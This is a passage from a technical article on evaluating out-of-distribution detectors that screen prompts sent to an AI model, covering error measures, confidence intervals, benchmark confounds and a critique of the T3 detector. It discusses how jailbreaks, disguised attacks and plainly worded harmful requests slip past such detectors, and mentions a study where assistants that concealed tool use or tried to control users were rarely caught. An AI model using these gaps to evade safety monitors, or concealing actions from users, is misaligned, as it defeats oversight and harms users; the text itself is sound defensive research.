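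Giving every cluster the same false-alarm rate may not minimize expected cost. In the same study, half of the unsafe examples fell in 2 to 9 clusters, out of 50 to 200 depending on the model, and many clusters contained none. A 5% false-alarm rate has no benefit in a cluster that never receives an unsafe input, so the expected-cost rule would raise the threshold there and lower it where unsafe inputs are common. If the rule were applied to languages or customer groups instead of clusters, some customers would face more false alarms because of what others in their group had sent. The operator has to decide whether the lower expected cost justifies that.

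## Measuring false alarms and misses

After setting the threshold, the operator runs the detector on the test set and counts the acceptable prompts it flags and the bad prompts it passes. A bad prompt is any prompt the operator wants flagged, whether off-topic or harmful. Researchers summarise these counts in several ways, and a detector can look excellent by one measure and nearly useless by another.

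### One detector, five measures

Suppose the scores of acceptable prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of bad prompts are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Every measure below is calculated from these two distributions. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

AUROC is the probability that a random bad prompt scores higher than a random acceptable one. Here the difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. It needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing two layers or two distance formulas during development. But it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which would be unacceptable in practice.

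An operator deciding whether to deploy the detector needs to know its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of acceptable prompts and 1 − Φ(2.33 − 2) ≈ 37% of bad prompts. Allowing 5% false alarms lowers the threshold to 1.645 and raises detection to 64%, while allowing only 0.1% reduces detection to 14%.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of acceptable prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of bad prompts of a known kind. That threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and 36% of acceptable prompts exceed it.

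Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate R, 2PR/(P + R). Both depend on how many prompts of each class the test set contains. With 1,000 prompts of each class, the 1% threshold produces 372 correct flags and 10 false ones, so precision is 97% and F1 is 0.54.

| Measure | Value in the example | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
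| AUROC | 0.92 | Which score or layer to develop further |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 37% | Whether the detector catches enough within the budget |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 36% | Whether a required detection rate is affordable |
| Precision at the 1% threshold | 97% if half the prompts are bad | How much trust or staff time a flag deserves |
| F1 at the 1% threshold | 0.54 if half the prompts are bad | At most, a rough comparison on one fixed test set |

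F1 is the least useful of these measures to an operator. A detector that flagged every prompt in this test set would have a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than 0.54. In one published comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, five methods with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.62 share an F1 of 0.8333, which is exactly what a detector would get by flagging everything when five in seven test prompts are bad.

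AUROC can also point to the wrong detector. Keep the acceptable scores and the mean of the bad scores as they are, and change only how widely the bad scores spread:

| Standard deviation of bad scores | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 95% detection | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 37% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 44% | 90% | 43% |

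The detector with the highest AUROC catches the fewest bad prompts when false alarms are limited to 1%, because those prompts' scores bunch together just below the threshold. This can happen with real scores. For several attack families, Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors caught far fewer attacks than they would if the scores followed two normal curves with equal spread and the same AUROC.

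*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that even a perfect AUROC only means that some threshold separates the classes. If the two groups of scores almost touch, a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. The paper proposes rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaging both error rates over all thresholds, which rewards a wide gap between the groups. However, squaring the distances changes this average, even though the detector flags the same prompts if the threshold is squared too. A plot of both error rates against the threshold also shows whether a small change in threshold would cause many errors.

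### The two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

"FPR at 95% TPR" has two meanings because papers differ over which class is positive. Ganguly and colleagues use it for the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of image benchmarks, uses it for the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses it the same way, but wrongly describes the result as a model's tendency to raise false alarms.

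Labels in papers often don't make clear which meaning is intended. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that cite one another and switch between the two meanings without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never state which class is positive. In the last two columns of the table above, both meanings give 36% when the spreads are equal, but when the bad scores are widely spread, one gives 90% and the other 43%.

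Another problem with the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is that it sets the threshold using outliers from the test set, which a live service does not have. A paper that reports this measure on ten benchmarks uses ten thresholds, but a service can use only one at a time.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold from in-distribution data, or from separate outliers, and keeping it for every test. When they tried this with ODIN, a detector based on an image classifier's confidence, a threshold that gave 5% false alarms missed 4% of outliers from one image collection, 11% from a second and 51% of photographs of house numbers. A threshold fitted to the house numbers would have brought the rates of false alarms and misses to about 18.5% each, but an operator who hadn't seen those photographs would have had no reason to choose it.

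### How rare bad prompts change the picture

Suppose a million prompts arrive and 100 of them are bad. At the 1% threshold in the example, the detector catches about 37 of the 100 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.4%. On the balanced test set, the same detector had a precision of 97% at the same threshold.

If π is the share of bad prompts, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

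A precision figure from a benchmark where half the prompts are bad must therefore be recalculated with this formula and a realistic π. The area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, depends on π in the same way. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because a detector that never flags anything classifies about 99.99% of these million prompts correctly, while the detector in the example classifies about 99.0% correctly.

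A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is bad by TPR/FPR. Here that ratio is 37, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into 37 to 9,999. The flag is strong evidence, but bad prompts are so rare that most flagged prompts are still acceptable. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the ratio to 138, but precision is still only 1.4%, and the detector catches 14 bad prompts. Half the flags would be correct only at a threshold of about 5.4, where the detector catches one bad prompt in 3,000. No realistic calibration set would be large enough to locate that threshold, since only one acceptable prompt in 30 million exceeds it.

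Operators rarely know π. They can estimate it by labelling a random sample of traffic, but if one prompt in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 will contain no bad prompts about 90% of the time. Reporting a range of plausible values for π, with the precision each implies, reflects this uncertainty better than reporting a single figure.

### How much a test set can show

If a detector catches 37 of 100 bad prompts, its true detection rate may not be 37%. When the test prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with that number. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the rate at which catching 37 or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which catching 37 or fewer would have that probability.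 The interval runs from 28% to 47% for 37 of 100 prompts, and narrows to 34% to 40% for 372 of 1,000. For false alarms, 10 flags among 1,000 acceptable prompts are compatible with true rates from 0.5% to 1.8%, so this result isn't enough to confirm that the detector stays within a 1% limit.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on a normal approximation that fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test set, have the same flaw because resampling a set with no misses can never produce one.

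Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, finds both the Wilson and exact intervals reasonable. When a miss would have serious consequences, an interval that tends to be too wide is probably the better choice.

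A result of zero misses has a simple bound, which follows from the same formula as the chance that a random sample contains no example of a rare use. After n independent bad prompts without a miss, the true miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. After 50 bad prompts without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 6%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 bad prompts without a single miss. (A two-sided exact interval gives 3.7/n, because it allows only 2.5% for each end.)

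Anglin gives sample sizes for planning a test. If the true detection rate is about 90%, an interval of ±5 percentage points requires 145 bad prompts, and ±2.5 points requires 562. If one prompt in 10,000 is bad, finding 145 in live traffic would mean labelling about 1.45 million prompts, so most test sets contain bad prompts that someone wrote for the purpose or collected elsewhere. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 1% to within ±0.2 points requires about 9,500 acceptable prompts.

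All these intervals treat the threshold as fixed, but it was estimated from a finite calibration set. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target false-alarm rate, the true false-alarm rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Across that range, the detection rate in the example with two normal curves varies from 28% to 45%, and adding bad prompts to the test set does not reduce this variation. Papers should therefore report the false-alarm rate measured on the test set alongside the detection rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on the same 2,160 safe conversations they used to measure the false-alarm rate, so that rate is 1% by construction.

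Near-duplicates reduce the effective size of a test set. If 500 attack prompts come from 50 templates with ten prompts each, the detector will tend to catch or miss all ten from a template. Anglin uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + ρ(B − 1). B is the number of prompts per group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With B = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 500 prompts carry as much information as 91 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that a group whose results always agree counts as a single observation.

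One public set of jailbreaks comes close to this extreme. Tehabsim and colleagues found that its prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. They therefore built 850 prompts, each with a different request. These cover a wider range of requests but still share one method of attack. Acceptable prompts have the same problem when a few customers send most of them. The remedy is to compute intervals by resampling whole customers or templates instead of single prompts.

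### Separate rates for each kind of prompt

An average detection rate can hide types of attack that a detector almost always misses. Feng and colleagues tested a guard model combined with two OOD scores on seven kinds of bad conversation, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. The detector caught 46% on average. It caught 90% of the conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, but only 2% of those in which the assistant concealed its use of a tool, and under 1% in two other categories, one of them insecure code.

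False alarms need the same breakdown. The detector that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations also flagged 98% of the safe ones in Swahili.

The average detection rate over all prompts can differ from the average over prompt types. If a detector catches 95% of 900 prompts of one type and 5% of 100 prompts of another, it catches 86% of all the prompts, but the average of the two types' rates is 50%. Neither average shows how well the detector does on each type, so neither can replace the two separate rates.

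Breaking the results down by attack type leaves fewer prompts in each group. One attack type in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues has 19 prompts, and one detector caught 14 of them, or 74%, with an exact 95% interval of 49% to 91%. With twelve attack types and one such interval for each, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate is up to 46% if the groups are independent. It is best to check a requirement such as "at least 80% of every known attack type" against the lower end of each interval, with enough prompts per type that a detector could pass.

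These intervals cover only the luck of which prompts ended up in the test set. They don't allow for attack types that nobody included.

### Designing a fair test

Outliers used to tune a detector can't also be used to test it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) showed this with images in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained classifiers to tell one image dataset from a second, which served as the outliers. The classifiers were nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but their average accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset replaced the outliers (guessing gives 50%). Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy. Even the best method averaged below 80% over all combinations of datasets.

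Tuning includes less obvious choices, such as how many neighbours to use and how to weight one score against another. Feng and colleagues chose their weights using only familiar kinds of safe and unsafe conversation.

The two classes in a test set should also match in everything except the property being tested, above all in source, length and format. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of prompts, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A simple classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using a model's activations. Because eleven of the datasets contain only one class, recognising a prompt's source often reveals its label. Fomin then trained detectors on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual kind of test to 0.912, and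 across four models the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. On one left-out dataset, a detector built on one model caught 99% of the attacks, while a detector built the same way on another model caught 0%.

Fomin mainly tested classifiers trained on labelled examples, but distance scores are vulnerable too. A Mahalanobis score was on average 5.8 points less accurate than the classifier in the left-out test. If the acceptable test prompts come from the same source as the reference set and the bad ones from elsewhere, the distance partly measures where a prompt came from. In the tests by Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, the safe examples are instructions to assistants, and many of the harmful ones come from social-media datasets. Adding harmless posts from those datasets would show how much of the distance is due to harm.

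*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a control that matches the classes even more closely. A language model rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Detectors that were at least 98% accurate on the original test data wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, the detectors mostly accepted them. The detectors had learned the form of the harmful prompts as well as, or instead of, their meaning.

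Simple baselines can reveal such problems before anyone builds a careful control. If prompt length or word counts alone separate the classes nearly as well as the detector does, the test set is too easy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a word-count classifier was over 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets. Controls also have limits. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a classification instruction to each prompt before reading the model's activations, which improved detection on benchmarks that control for such confounds. The paper does not claim that the detector recognises harmfulness itself.

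Rates measured on any fixed set of prompts do not carry over to people who adapt their prompts to the detector.

Wrong labels matter most at low false-alarm rates. If 50 of 10,000 "acceptable" test prompts are really bad and the detector flags all of them, they account for half of a 1% false-alarm rate. Harm labels can be very inaccurate. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm. Rechecking only the prompts that the detector flagged is less work because there are few of them, but it makes the detector look better than it is. Each flagged prompt that turns out to be bad removes a false alarm and adds a detection, while bad prompts that the detector passed keep their "acceptable" label and never count as misses. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the prompts that passed,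 without seeing the scores.

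## Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

A distance score measures how unusual a prompt is relative to the reference set. Many people who build these detectors want to find harmful prompts, so they assume that harmful prompts lie farther away than harmless ones, but whether they do depends on which prompts people send.

### Four kinds of prompt

A message to the shop's assistant can be usual or unusual, and harmless or harmful.

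| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | "Where is my parcel? It was due on Tuesday." | "Which address are my ex-wife's boots going to?" |
| Unusual | "Please put your returns policy into rhyming Latin for a school play." | "Write a program that tries stolen card numbers on a checkout page until one works." |

A distance detector passes the questions about the parcel and the ex-wife's address, and flags the Latin request and the stolen-card program. If it is used to detect harm, it is right about the parcel and the stolen cards but wrong about the other two. Measuring distance more accurately doesn't help, because the Latin request is unusual and the address question does resemble ordinary delivery questions. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because a threshold high enough to pass the Latin request may also pass the card program, and one low enough to catch the address question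 would flag a large share of honest delivery questions.

Suppose a detector flags every unusual prompt and no others. Its detection rate for harm is then the share of harmful prompts that are unusual, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that are unusual. If these shares are 60% and 2%, the detector misses 40% of harmful prompts however good its embedding model is, and its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.02)/2 = 0.79. If harmful prompts are unusual less often than harmless ones, AUROC falls below 0.5.

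### Why harm might be unusual

In *Trust The Typical* (February 2026), Ganguly and colleagues made the strongest case for the assumption. They argue that legitimate requests, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of an embedding space, which they call the typical set. In information theory, that term refers to the outcomes that a random source nearly always produces. They expect attacks to fall outside this region because they think an attack has to depart from ordinary language to work.

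Developers train models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, which lends this some support. An attacker then has to try role play, encodings or other phrasings that the training did not cover. A distance detector could catch those odd phrasings while the model refuses the plain requests. But this fails when the wording doesn't reveal the harm. A model is unlikely to refuse the question about the ex-wife's boots, so the person asking has no reason to phrase it oddly.

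### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

The detector, called T3, adapts a method for images that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) published in *Forte*. It works as follows:

1. Three embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each convert the prompt into a vector, which the software scales to length 1.
2. For each model, the software draws a ball around every reference prompt, reaching as far as that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The feature called precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and 0 if it doesn't. Density is the share of the balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k.
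3. The software also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball. Coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference prompt and 0 if it contains none.
4. Four features from each of three models give twelve numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, the software splits about 40,000 safe prompts into two random halves and scores one half against the other.
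5. A mixture of up to 64 Gaussians, or a one-class support vector machine, learns the distribution of these twelve numbers. The less probable a new prompt's numbers are, the higher its score.

Precision and recall here are properties of a single prompt, unrelated to the error measures of the same names. Ganguly and colleagues fit the detector without any harmful prompts.

### What the detector caught

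Ganguly and colleagues define their main error measure, FPR@95, as the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, but their published figures appear to be miss rates at 5% false alarms, which the label can also mean. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. In another test, the rate of 22.17% matches 133 of 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The table below therefore lists the figures as miss rates. Ranges cover the two versions of T3, and the last column gives the paper's results for a plain Mahalanobis distance.

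| Harmful test prompts | AUROC of T3 | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social-media posts) | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% | 0.73 |
| HatEval (tweets) | 0.98–0.99 | 4.1–4.5% | 0.70 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.92–0.97 | 17–21% | 0.62 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% | 0.54 |
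| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 59–68% | 0.22 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% | 0.23 |

A detector that flagged prompts at random would miss 95% at this false-alarm rate, so T3 is not much better than random on XSTest. DuoGuard, a safety classifier, did better than T3 there, with an AUROC of 0.84, but did worse than T3 on JailbreakBench, with 0.68.

Some of the sets in the lower half of the table, including HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct, consist largely of harmful requests in plain words. The argument that attacks must be unusual gives no reason to expect distance to catch these, and a well-trained model may refuse many of them. The poor results are therefore evidence against distance as a general detector of harm, but weaker evidence on whether it can catch disguised attacks.

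### Source, style and harm

The safe prompts in most of these tests are instructions to assistants, while the posts in OffensEval and HatEval come from social media. The posts are hateful or offensive, but they also contain hashtags and user names and don't ask for anything. A detector could therefore reach the same 0.99 by recognising either hate or social media posts.

The missing comparison with harmless posts would be easy to make, because hate-speech datasets usually contain them too. If harmless posts were as far from the reference set as offensive ones, the distance would reflect the fact that the texts are posts rather than that they are offensive.

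The rest of the table fits the second explanation better than the first. T3 does best on posts, which look least like instructions, and generally does badly where the harmful prompts have the same form as the safe ones. AdvBench is the exception, possibly because its requests closely resemble one another and the features that compare each prompt with its batch detect this similarity.

Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.23 on XSTest. In 77% of pairs, the harmful prompt was closer to the reference mean than the safe one, and so less unusual by this measure. This is probably because XSTest's prompts are short, simple questions, while the safe collection also contains long, elaborate instructions.

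Better evidence comes from OR-Bench, where safe and toxic prompts share a source. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 safe OR-Bench prompts as reference data and tested on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 and missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. On the same data, two simpler methods scored 0.79 (nearest-neighbour) and 0.75 (a mixture of Gaussians). So some of the distance probably comes from content, although toxic prompts may still differ from safe ones in subject and length. The other comparison within one source, between better and worse replies in hh-rlhf, gave an AUROC near 0.5, partly because the reference data was contaminated.

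OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and its safe prompts sound dangerous enough for models to refuse them. This makes them a good test of how a detector handles unusual but harmless prompts. However, Ganguly and colleagues put 3,500 of them in the reference set, so such prompts were no longer unusual relative to it. The result shows that an operator can protect a known class of odd but harmless prompts from being flagged by collecting examples, but not how often a detector fitted to ordinary instructions would flag them.

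Two further tests have similar limits:

- In WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with human labels on its test portion, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if its label was "harmful" or if it was adversarial in style. A harmless request written like a jailbreak therefore counts as a correct detection when T3 flags it. The AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 mixes the two columns of the four-case table.
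- The attack that disguises demands as a student's questions, on which T3 reached 0.98, supplied 46 prompts, while the safe prompts came from a general instruction set. Harmless questions in the same student style would show whether the detector reacts to the demand or to the disguise.

### A prompt that arrives alone

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch, as a small example shows. Let k = 1, and let four reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each has a ball of radius 1. A safe prompt at 1.4 and an attack at 6 are each tested in a batch with one other prompt.

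| Prompt | Other prompt in the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, at 1.4 | Safe, at 2.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attack, at 6 | Attack, at 6.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, at 6 | Safe, at 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a second attack is nearby, the ball around the first is tiny and contains no reference prompts. But if the only other prompt is a safe one, the ball must be large enough to reach it, so it also contains reference prompts, and the attack gets the same recall and coverage as the safe prompt.

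The same result holds for other numbers. Suppose every other prompt in the batch comes from the reference distribution. The reference prompts and the other batch prompts are then random draws from the same distribution, so sorting them by distance to the attack puts them in random order. Recall and coverage depend only on how many reference prompts come before the k-th batch prompt in that order. That number has the same distribution for an attack as for a safe prompt, however far away the attack is, so neither feature on its own can detect a single attack in an otherwise ordinary batch.

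Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without these two features, using only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch. On four sets of toxic or harmful text, the reported error rate rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. AUROC was still 0.95 to 0.97, so the reduced detector is useful on this kind of text, but its higher error rates better indicate how T3 would perform on one attack among thousands of ordinary messages. The experiment did not include any of the jailbreak sets, on which even the full detector performs poorly.

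Descriptions of the method do not make clear what the test batches contained. In a conference poster, Ganguly and colleagues describe testing on a mixture of safe and outlying prompts. ICICLE's *Tutorials*, from a US research institute, include an example for the image version of the software that passes the two groups to the evaluation separately. If the software also builds a separate batch from each group, every attack is batched only with other attacks, which is the most favourable case for the detector.

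Expected recall also depends on batch size, and Ganguly and colleagues prove that it is k/n for a safe prompt in a batch of n. In their speed test, they fitted T3 to 1,000 safe prompts, which the usual split divides into halves of 500, and then ran it on batches of 32. With the same k, a safe prompt's expected recall in those batches is about 16 times what it was during fitting. They found that T3 adds only 1.5% to 6% to the time a model takes to generate text, but they did not measure detection or false alarms in that setting.

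A message that arrives alone has no batch neighbours, so the software cannot set the radius of the ball around it. An operator could compare each message with a stored batch of acceptable prompts, but recall and coverage would then be uninformative, by the argument above. A stored batch of attacks would make them informative about similar attacks, but would also turn the detector partly into a block list. The simplest remedy is to use only precision and density, which also keeps the score independent of other customers' messages.

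### Two results for Mahalanobis distance

In a demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for Euclidean distance. But on the six toxicity benchmarks in their appendix, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance averages only 0.66, and on most of the other sets it is below 0.5.

The reference data may explain part of the difference. All 10,000 safe texts in the demonstration come from Alpaca, a single instruction dataset, while the benchmark tests use a mixture of sources. Prompts from one source vary less, so text from any other source stands out, whether toxic or not. Harmless instructions from another dataset might have scored nearly as far from the reference data as the toxic texts did.

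The result may also have a statistical explanation. The description of the demonstration mentions no separate safe prompts for testing. If the demonstration used the same 10,000 prompts to compute both the covariance matrix and the safe scores, those prompts' distances are too small, as in the earlier example with 10,000 reference prompts. For Gaussian data with 1,024 dimensions, a new, harmless Alpaca instruction would have a larger distance than one of the original 10,000 in about 96% of pairs. An AUROC of 0.944 could therefore arise even if toxicity had no effect on the distances.

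The low figures in the main comparison are also an unfair measure of simple distances. Ganguly and colleagues adapted nine detectors to embeddings, most of them built for image classifiers, and some lost the property that makes them work. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for instance, needs a background distribution broader than the reference data. The adapted version fits the reference Gaussian to a random subset of the safe prompts and the background Gaussian to all of them. Both describe the same distribution, so subtracting the background distance removes most of the signal along with the noise.

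The plain nearest-neighbour distance is a more informative baseline, reaching 0.77 to 0.84 on the toxicity sets and 0.22 to 0.67 on the others. T3 clearly improves on it there, but part of that margin depends on batches of similar attacks and part on the embedding models. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 40%.

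### Can features separate the groups at all?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (July 2025), Li and colleagues (a different group from the SCOPE researchers) raise an objection that applies even when harm is not at issue. A distance detector checks whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues give two reasons why one can be true without the other.

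The features may not separate the groups at all, as with the dogs that an image classifier represented as cats. To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each one they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the features to tell familiar images from outliers, and tested it on new images from the same two groups. Real detectors aren't trained on the outliers they have to detect, so the researchers treat the oracle's remaining error as a lower bound for every method that uses those features. The oracle still made substantial errors on the harder outliers. Even with the features of a much larger model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on the hardest set.

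Li and colleagues call this error "irreducible", which is too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If outliers surround the familiar images, no flat boundary separates the two groups well, but distance from the centre separates them easily. The oracle's errors show that separation is difficult, but they don't prove that no other score could do better.

The features may also contain the necessary information in directions that nobody can identify in advance. A one-dimensional example from the paper can be extended to show how costly this is. Let acceptable points have mean 0 and outliers mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score that rises only towards the outliers has an AUROC of 0.92. Distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags acceptable points on the far left. Now add dimensions in which the two groups don't differ:

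| Number of dimensions | AUROC of the squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 0.52 |

Anyone who knows the direction in which the outliers differ can separate them as easily as before. The distance hides them because it also adds up chance variation in every other direction.

Li and colleagues found the same effect in real image features. They ran a principal component analysis on familiar images and outliers together, and kept the number of axes that worked best for Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But axes that suited one set of outliers worsened detection of two others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant variation, helped little or not at all with vision transformers, the newer of the two model types they tested.

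It is unclear whether typicality is a better guide than distance, because whether something is typical depends on which summary one computes. Nearly all points drawn from a standard Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions have a length close to 32 and coordinates that average close to 0. A vector of zeros is therefore highly atypical by its length but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates. T3 uses four neighbourhood features, and information theory does not single these out or connect them with harm.

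### How far the objection carries over to prompts

All the distance experiments in that paper use images, and its one language experiment tests a text classifier's confidence instead. The best reply is therefore that an embedding model trained on varied text should represent far more differences between inputs than a narrow image classifier does. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps, but not that it solves the problem.

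The results on text suggest that the reply answers the first reason better than the second. On the fine boundary between kinds of banking request, a linear readout trained on known outliers did far better than Mahalanobis distance, although its layer was also better chosen. The model evidently contained the information, but the distance did not use most of it. Harm may often be a faint direction of this kind. "Which address are my boots going to?" and the question about the ex-wife's boots differ by one word, and nothing in a distance gives that word more weight than the difference between boots and sandals.

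Ganguly and colleagues tried to make harm more prominent in the representation by having a language model write a short safety analysis of each prompt and putting it before the prompt when computing the embedding. On OR-Bench, this lowered the one-class version's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.86. They think the analysis made borderline safe prompts look more like harmful ones. On toxic text in several languages other than English, the analysis improved the mixture version, for example from 0.96 to 0.98 in German. They concluded that the gains did not justify the extra computation.

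Ganguly and colleagues also reply, correctly, that every safety method depends on its training data and that safety classifiers fail on unfamiliar text too. But a classifier can learn from labelled examples that requests for another person's address are a problem. A distance detector cannot learn this from cleaner reference data, because honest questions about delivery addresses belong in the reference set and the harmful requests lie among them. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a method that reasons about intent in such cases.

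The objection matters much less in a narrow service, where the operator wants to stop anything unusual. Ganguly and colleagues describe a mathematics assistant whose reference set is mathematical problems and whose outliers are questions about philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly every method detected these outliers extremely well, including the simple ones that failed to detect harmful prompts. Requests just outside a service's scope are much harder to detect, as the banking results showed, but the detector still measures something close to what the operator cares about.

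If the shop's assistant should handle only orders and returns, flagging the Latin verse is correct, not an error. The question about the ex-wife's boots still isn't flagged, so the shop needs a different safeguard, such as letting the assistant disclose a delivery address only to the customer who placed the order.

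## Keeping the false-alarm rate on live traffic

A threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within its target as long as new acceptable prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. On live traffic, that condition can fail even if the operator computed the threshold correctly. Users may change, for example when the shop starts selling tents and customers ask about poles and groundsheets. The operator may install a new version of the language model or change the template around each message, so that the same words produce different vectors. Or the calibration prompts may never have resembled real use, because staff wrote them or copied them from a public dataset before the service had customers.

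### How far the rate can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. One such set contains every prompt that scores above the threshold τ. If ε is the total variation distance between acceptable calibration prompts and acceptable live prompts, then

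P_live(s(x) > τ) ≤ P_cal(s(x) > τ) + ε.

The first term on the right averages at most α over calibration sets, so the live false-alarm rate averages at most α + ε. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) states this bound in a study of phishing classifiers. Suppose 3% of the shop's acceptable messages are now about tents, which no calibration prompt mentioned, and the rest are as before. Then ε is 3%. If the detector flags every tent message, the false-alarm rate is 0.97 × 1% + 3% = 3.97%, just under the 4% bound.

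ε is very hard to estimate. Most prompts longer than a few words occur only once, so even two samples from the same distribution share few texts. If a classifier identifies which of two equally large collections a prompt came from with accuracy A, ε is at least 2A − 1. Bista and colleagues could identify the source of an email from its words 97.7% of the time. For two equally common sources, that accuracy would put ε above 95%, and the bound for a 1% budget would be useless.

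The rates they measured were far lower. They set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate email from one public collection and tested it on legitimate email from another. A fine-tuned BERT model flagged 2.1%. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o flagged 1.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% both ways. The collections differed mostly in ways that hardly affected the scores. The change in the false-alarm rate depends on how the two score distributions differ above the threshold. Measuring that difference requires a sample of acceptable live prompts, and an operator who has one can count the false alarms directly.

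### When the model changes

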